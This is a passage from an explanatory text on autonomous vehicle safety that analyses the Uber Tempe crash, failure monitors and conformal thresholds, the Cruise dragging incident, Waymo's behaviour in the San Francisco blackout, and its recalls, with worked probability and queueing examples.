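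After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software identified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, the simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle another category missing from its model.

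The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, which left the driver as the only safeguard against a mistake by Uber's software. Uber did this because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

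### The driver who was supposed to watch

Uber's design also relied on the driver to watch the road and react in time. In-car video showed her looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier lap of the same stretch of road where the crash happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

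The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to monitor the road. But the NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The assumption that drivers will stay alert can therefore become less accurate as the software improves.

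Uber had weakened this safeguard a few months earlier. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for recording events and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. If two people had each looked down 34 percent of the time, independently, both would have been looking down at once only about 12 percent of the time.

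The company also had evidence that drivers were not always watching the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it reviewed some of the video from inside its cars and found 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom reviewed video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings.

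Uber's testing group had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB said the contributing causes included inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to the company's safety culture. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

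### Signs that a model is failing

The software's changing classifications were a sign of trouble. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) uses the crash to motivate a simple rule. The software should assign a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In Tempe, the software had already broken this rule 4.2 seconds before impact. A monitor could check the rule without classifying the object, but it would have to track the same object over time. Uber's software treated the woman as a new object each time it changed her class, so the monitor would have needed its own tracker.

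Hekmatnejad and colleagues apply their rules to recordings rather than to cars on the road. In one example from a public set of driving images, an object classified as a cyclist is classified as a pedestrian two frames later, so a strict version of the rule would also raise alarms in ordinary traffic. They suggest a looser version that requires the right class in four frames out of five.

A more general method is to compare the model's predictions with what happens next. If the model predicts an observation $\hat x_t$ and the sensors record $x_t$, a prediction-error monitor raises an alarm when the distance $\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert$ passes a threshold. For a model that predicts probabilities, the corresponding measure is surprise:

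$$\text{surprise}=-\log_2 P(x_t\mid \text{what came before})$$

An observation that the model gave a 1 in 10 chance has a surprise of 3.3 bits, which is unremarkable. Five in a row add up to 16.6 bits, or a probability of 1 in 100,000. The car's prediction that the woman was stationary was off by nearly 6 feet after one second, but a monitor that discarded its history each time the car reclassified her could not have added up the errors.

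A threshold on prediction error comes with no guarantee by itself, and it is useful only if the model predicts well in normal conditions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that model-based fault detection assumes a very accurate model of the system's dynamics, which is hard to obtain. The method also misses harm that the model has no variable for. The box-pushing robot would have had no prediction error as it dirtied the rug, because the box moved exactly as its model predicted.

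Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data. A detector might measure the input's distance from the nearest training examples, or it might use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild inputs and usually rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a method for an autonomous ship that predicts the ship's next state and then uses an autoencoder to judge whether that state is unfamiliar, which gives some advance warning.

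A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs needs a measure of similarity that reflects danger. Otherwise it could flag a harmless but unusual billboard and miss a hazard made up entirely of familiar parts. People, bicycles and streetlit roads are common sights for a test car, so it is hard to know whether the detector would have responded to the woman in Tempe. It may also reject familiar inputs, as Dietterich's insect classifier did.

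### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the threshold. It works with any score, including prediction error or distance from the training data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses it to set the threshold at the highest score recorded in any of 19 successful runs of a robot.

Suppose the robot then makes another successful run under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the other 19, so each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold, and so causes a false alarm, is therefore at most 1 in 20. In general, for $n$ runs and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest of the recorded maxima, where

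$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$$

With $n=19$ and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 19.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old runs and the new one is equally probable. It holds even if the score is a poor indicator of failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Its guarantee, too, covers only false alarms in successful runs, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

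Luo and colleagues reverse the guarantee to limit missed warnings. Their system for drivers simulates where nearby cars will go and computes a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. It sets its warning threshold using recorded situations that were dangerous. They show that about 30 of these can be enough to guarantee that the system misses no more than 5 percent of dangerous situations. The guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator causes more false alarms. A system that always warned would also satisfy the guarantee. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a robot raises an alert when its state is close to one that a person has marked as unsafe, and lowering the permitted miss rate can likewise increase false alarms.

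Luo and colleagues also explain that the guarantee covers each dangerous situation separately, so misses can still come in clusters. This hardly matters to a driver who may face one collision in a lifetime, but it could matter a great deal to a company with thousands of cars. They found little clustering in two sets of real driving data.

Exchangeability is the harder condition to meet when a model is incomplete. If none of the recorded dangers involves someone crossing outside a crosswalk, the first such crossing is not exchangeable with them, and the 5 percent limit does not apply to it.

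### Why false alarms led to a delay

Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Some invented numbers show why this is a hard problem. Suppose that 1 detection in 10,000 is a real hazard, and that a detector catches 99 percent of hazards but also fires on 1 percent of everything else. In a million detections there are 100 hazards, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also fires on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless detections. The share of alarms that are real is

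$$\frac{99}{99+9{,}999}\approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 in 100. A car that braked hard at every alarm would be wrong 99 times for each time it was right.

Hard braking is also risky because the car behind may not stop in time. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a good monitor makes the system safer without making it less available, so it should intervene only when necessary.

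Requiring a second detection makes alarms much more reliable if the two detections are independent. If the detector has to fire twice, it catches about 98 of the 100 hazards and fires falsely about 100 times, so about half the alarms are real. With three independent checks, about 99 percent are real. Uber's delay gave the software time for this kind of confirmation. But successive readings from the same sensors and software are far from independent, because whatever caused the first error is likely to cause another a moment later. The car also travels 19 metres during each second of waiting at 43 mph.

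False alarms are less disruptive when the car responds mildly. A car that slowed down when an object's class kept changing would lose a little time if the object proved harmless. Uber's software had no such intermediate response to the woman before the situation became an emergency. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had also improved other parts of the software.

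### How well monitors perform now

Recent monitors can predict many failures on recorded data. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors on two driving systems, one that maps the lanes and one that plans the car's path. They scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

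| What the monitor used | Lane mapping | Path planning |
|---|---|---|
| The network's internal state | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Information available from outside the network | 0.825 | 0.924 |

For path planning, the outside information was the car's own motion, its driving command and its planned path. Anyone with this information could build a monitor without access to the network's internals, which might make independent checks easier. AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so the hypothetical detector above can have an AUROC of at least 0.98 even though 99 percent of its alarms are false.

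*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines two monitors for automated vehicles. One compares different kinds of perception models and reports disagreements between them. Such models should be less likely to share errors than the members of an ensemble. The other monitor checks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour. In early trials, both monitors detected the problems they were designed to find. The evaluation was qualitative, tested each monitor separately, and did not yet include measurements on public roads.

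Failure detectors tested on robots can have false-alarm rates far from what a vehicle would need. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared detectors that used conformal thresholds. On real robots, the RND-OE detector raised false alarms in 60.2 percent of successful runs. The conformal guarantee does not rule this out if the test runs differ from those used to set the threshold. A small calibration set can also produce a poor threshold by chance.

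The surgical-robot experiments used 20 successful runs per task to measure false alarms. A detector that raised none in 20 runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 runs without a false alarm.

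## When the fallback fails: the Cruise crash of 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

A fallback is whatever takes over when a system can no longer operate normally. In Uber's test car, it was the driver. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so its software has to stop where it is, pull over or ask a remote worker for help. Choosing among these options also depends on the software's model of what is around and underneath the car, and on its designers' model of how soon a remote worker will answer. These models were wrong in two San Francisco incidents.

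### Minimal risk conditions

A fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The term comes from J3016, a document in which the engineering society SAE International defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading because the risk need not be the lowest available, and J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car parked across a railway line would be stable and stopped, but a train could hit it.

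Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), matched its fallbacks to how much the car could still do. A car with a tolerable fault finished its trip under stricter limits, and one with a worse fault pulled over. If part of the main driving system failed, the car slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If all of it failed, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

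This scale covers faults inside the car, which the car can often detect by monitoring its own parts. After a collision, the software must also determine what the car hit and where that person or object is now.

### How a pullover became a dragging

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of its worst crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

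| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her |
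| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | Just above 0 | The car begins to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car stops for good |

The Cruise car accelerated while the pedestrian was in its lane because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, not what would happen if the Nissan hit her. After that impact, the software tracked her only intermittently.

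Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane. It also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before she landed in the car's lane. Koopman argues that a person being struck in the next lane should have been enough warning.

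The car's response after the impact made the pedestrian's injuries much worse. To determine where the car had been hit, the software used the last tracked position of the object involved. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's body hid all of her from the lidar sensors except a raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered a pullover to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.

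The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was even after this mistake. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

In Tempe, Uber's software failed partly because it kept changing the victim's classification. Cruise's collision response guarded against that problem by treating everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian, but it had no equally cautious rule for uncertainty about where the person was. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and carried out the response its designers had chosen for one.

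A monitor of the car's own motion cut the dragging short. It had no information about people, but it detected that the car was not moving as commanded. The woman's body resisted the car and made a wheel slip, and the mismatch between wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman thinks a brief wait for their guidance would have been worth blocking the lane. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured moving because critics had attacked the company over stranded robotaxis blocking traffic. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and not driven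 on without investigating.

### The recall and the end of Cruise's robotaxis

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later the company paused its whole driverless fleet. It then recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

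Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the estimated rates, the chance of driving that far without such a collision is about 61 to 95 percent. Cruise was therefore unlikely to discover the flaw through ordinary driving, and a record without such a collision would have been weak evidence that the fallback was safe.

Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary on October 2. The company was assessing its own software, and its engineers already knew the details of the crash, so the claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had by then stopped operating and that none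 of its driving software remained on public roads. That left no driverless fleet in which to test whether the remedy worked.

Cruise was penalized for how it reported the crash, not for how the car drove. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3, but its written report to NHTSA that day omitted it, as did another report eight days later. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 criminal fine, and Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports a further $112,500 settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission.

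Quinn Emanuel's investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but they did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge that included intent to impede or influence the federal investigation. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and resources the work would need (GM, 2024).

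### Waymo's cars in the dark

One could conclude from the Cruise crash that a robotaxi should stay still and wait for a person. Two years later, many robotaxis in the same city did that at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a blackout across about a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 customers were without power. Traffic signals went dark, and robotaxis from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing.

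Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, instructed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

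The number of Waymo cars that got stuck remains uncertain. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, a report on a city hearing in March 2026, gives 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. That is under 1 percent of the number of successful crossings, but it includes only cases that somebody reported. When a state judge and regulators questioned Waymo in January, its lawyer called the number of stalled cars a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

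The cause is also partly in dispute. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo does not mention this in its account. The difference affects the remedy, because extra remote staff cannot help a car that has no connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection but that regulators had required one.

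The stalled cars took time from people already dealing with an emergency. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony from Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management. Police had to help clear Waymo's cars from at least four intersections, and one responder spent nearly an hour on hold with the company. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles on their way to the burning substation.

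### Why the backup was too small

At the hearing, Waymo revealed that about 70 people at a time were available to help its cars worldwide. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) gives the size of the fleet as more than 2,500. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$ and each occupies someone for a time $S$, the average number of people busy is

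$$L=\lambda S$$

Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes one minute to answer. That keeps about 17 people busy (1,000/60). If each car instead asks once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive each minute, and answering them without delay takes 200 people.

With only 70 people to answer them, the requests form a queue, even though they are no harder to answer than before. The 70 people can answer 70 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 14 minutes. If a car drives for four minutes between requests and spends one minute getting help, it waits for the other nine or so. At any moment, about 720 cars are standing still, either waiting or getting help.

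A company would have had good reason to think 70 people were plenty. On a normal day, one car needs help because of a badly parked van and another because of roadworks several miles away. These requests are nearly independent, so large numbers of them rarely coincide. With an average of 17 open requests, there would be more than 30 at once only about 0.1 percent of the time. The chance of 200 or more cars needing help in the same minute would be less than 1 in $10^{140}$.

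The blackout was a common-cause failure, in which one event makes many parts of a system fail together. Every car approaching a dark signal may request help for the same reason, so multiplying the cars' separate probabilities of requesting help does not give the probability that they all request it at once. This is an error in the model of demand for help, even if each car's model of the road is good.

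Growth can hide this problem. A company with 10,000 cars would have about 167 open requests on average in normal conditions, and around 205 people would cover nearly all the random variation. If an outage caused each car to send a request every ten minutes, the company would need about five times as many people, and at one request every five minutes it would need about ten times as many. A larger fleet needs less spare capacity per car for independent requests, but demand from a common cause grows in proportion to the fleet.

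A common cause can also disable several safeguards together. The outage that made the cars request remote assistance also congested the streets that staff would need to reach them, and it may have cut the cars' connection. Stalled cars then blocked each other, as Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in images from that day. Staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately.

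### What Waymo changed

One remedy is to keep more remote staff in reserve. The Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It announced software updates that give its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation, and said it would revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

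If outage information cut requests from each of the 1,000 cars from one every five minutes to one every 30, about 33 people could handle them instead of 200. But the cars would then go through many crossings without a human check, and if the outage information or the rule for using it is wrong, all the cars may make the same mistake.

Waymo has since said that it updated the software to prevent a repeat, but its announcement contains no test results, and the cars' performance in smaller outages had not predicted their performance in a large one. Its cars have continued to obstruct traffic in other conditions. The day before the March hearing, one stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and take another route.

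On July 4, 2026, stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's holiday celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders. The July gridlock does not show that the update for dark signals failed, because it came from a holiday crowd and not a blackout. After the blackout, Koopman had already said that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

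## Waymo's recalls for school buses, floods and closed freeway lanes

The San Francisco blackout was one of several situations that Waymo's cars handled badly in 2025 and 2026. The company described many of the others in recall reports to NHTSA. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires manufacturers to report any safety defect they find, even if they have already fixed it. The recall it covers, from May 2025, was for software that sometimes failed to detect thin objects such as chains and gates. Waymo had updated all the affected cars months earlier.

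Waymo owns its cars and can update them over the air, so a recall does not have to take any of them off the road. The company also writes the recall reports, so the stated causes are its own account.

| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Known events | Interim limit | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates | 1,212 | At least 7 low-speed crashes | None reported | Software, late 2024 |
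| December 2025 (25E084) | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | None listed | Software, November 2025 |
| May 2026 (26E026) | Slowed for floodwater but drove on | 3,791 | 1 | Weather and map restrictions | In development when filed |
| June 2026 (26E035) | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | No freeway driving | Software, June 2026 |
| November 2026 (26E086) | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving | In development when filed |
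| November 2026 (26E087) | Moved off against an officer's signal | 4,488 | 1 crash | None reported | Software, September to November 2026 |

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an older feature that made the cars avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and to a software release of August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

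The older feature did not cause this behaviour until the new prediction method began to trigger it. Engineers who tested either part alone could have missed the problem.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side. It passed close to students getting off.

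Waymo dates the first known event to September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. The cars received the 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, and Waymo reported no collisions. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles, or a century of driving for someone who covers 12,000 miles a year. This rate excludes violations that nobody recorded.

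The violations continued after the update. The Austin school district had documented 19, at least five of them after Waymo told it about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. The recall report two weeks later lists only the software update as a remedy. In March 2026, the NTSB said it was investigating another illegal pass from that January, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

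On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the public version hides the total.

The fix was clearly incomplete, but without the total number of violations, the fact that most came after it does not show how much it helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year passed between then and the query. If the cars committed ten violations a week before the update and two a week afterwards, there would be 90 violations in the first nine weeks and 100 in the next 50. Most would then have come after the update, even though it had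 cut the weekly rate by 80%.

Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

### Floods

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The flood swept the car away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

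The report does not explain why the car did not stop. The software may have underestimated the depth or given too little weight to the chance of losing control. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, where the worst likely outcome is a splash, but it provides much less protection when the water can carry the car away.

The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to restrict its service in places and at times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower roads that the April restrictions did not cover.

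### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Over the following year, it repeatedly had to take its cars off freeways.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
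| May 18 | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 16 | Waymo begins to update the software |
| June 25 | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| June 29 | All driverless cars have the update |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| November 9 | Three more |
| November 11 | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides nationwide |
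| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall |

The amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo filed on July 2, dates the cars' return to June 25, four days before the last cars received the new software. Press accounts differ on the date, and some say only that it was in the summer.

Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one of the incidents in May to CBS San Francisco. He said he and his fiancée were on their way home from San Mateo when their car sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes him as saying he thought they would die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

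The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its November restriction on two incidents. In one, three cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. The DMV dated the incidents November 5 and 6, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026), so the three cars in Waymo's recall report for November 9 may have been in a separate event.

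The DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. On the same day, Waymo suspended its other freeway services, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Freeway rides remained suspended on November 30, when *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

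The June update did not prevent a second series of incursions of about the same size. The table lists 13 incursions in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The comparison is rough because the fleet had grown and Waymo had added freeway service in Austin. All 13 spring incursions happened on only three dates, presumably because cars running the same software can mishandle the same closure.

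This grouping makes a fix hard to evaluate. The first incident in the November recall was on October 1, more than three months after the cars began to return. If there were none in between, reviewers at the end of September would have found 14 weeks without an incursion and might have concluded that the update worked.

### A mistake in weighing hazards

The original filing of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incursions to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car can correctly identify a closed lane and still drive into it.

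Suppose a truck is braking ahead, and the planner assigns a penalty of 4 to staying behind it. The car could instead go between two cones into the next lane. The planner assigns this a penalty of $wp$, where $p$ is the probability that the lane is closed and $w$ is the penalty for entering a closed lane. The car takes the option with the lower penalty.

- If $w=3$, changing lanes costs at most 3, so the car drives between the cones even when it is certain that the lane is closed. Better cameras would make no difference.
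- If $w=10$, the car stays out whenever $p$ is above 0.4. It still enters if it sees the cones poorly and puts the probability at 0.3.
- If $w=100$, the car stays out whenever $p$ is above 0.04. A stray cone beside an open lane could then stop it from avoiding a real hazard.

The remedy therefore has to improve both the penalty and the estimate of $p$. According to the amended report, Waymo's update helped cars recognize construction zones better and gave those zones more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be in one, which helps when the first two improvements fail.

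The school bus recall involved a similar error, since the cars prioritized avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped. Both errors count as gaps in the model under the convention used for the puddle. Waymo's designers would presumably have agreed at once that a car should not drive among road workers to avoid a braking truck, or pass a stopped school bus to get out of the bus's way.

### An officer the car could no longer see

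The second November recall followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

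The car had recognized the signal but apparently did not retain the order while the officer was out of sight. This is an error about the present state, like that of the robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. A human driver would normally remember the order and wait.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash. It finished the rollout on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

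### What each remedy can cover

Waymo's quickest remedy was to stop driving in the conditions that caused trouble. A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and hours. Narrowing the domain prevents a known failure as long as the company can tell when the excluded condition applies, but it does not make the software more capable. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map, while floods are harder because the company has to predict where water will collect. The Austin school district's request would have been fairly easy to meet because schools publish their hours, but it would have interrupted the service twice a day.

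Narrowing the domain also has side effects. A trip that avoids the freeway takes longer and uses city streets, which have more pedestrians and school buses. City streets also have closed lanes and officers directing traffic, and the DMV's order does not cover them. Most importantly, somebody has to recognise a dangerous condition before excluding it. Waymo had offered freeway rides for about five months before the incidents in Phoenix led it to restrict them.

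Map changes are more selective. If a road agency announces that a ramp will close at ten o'clock, Waymo can mark the ramp as closed, so the car does not have to recognise the sign. This could have prevented the April incidents, because those construction zones were planned. Map changes cannot help with a traffic break, which moves along the freeway and may last only minutes. Maps can also be wrong, as when a mislabelled lane edge let Cruise's car continue its pullover.

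A software patch can handle closures that are not on any map, and it keeps the service running. But a patch changes only the behaviour that engineers have identified, and it can introduce new faults. Waymo had to patch its August 2025 update within three months.
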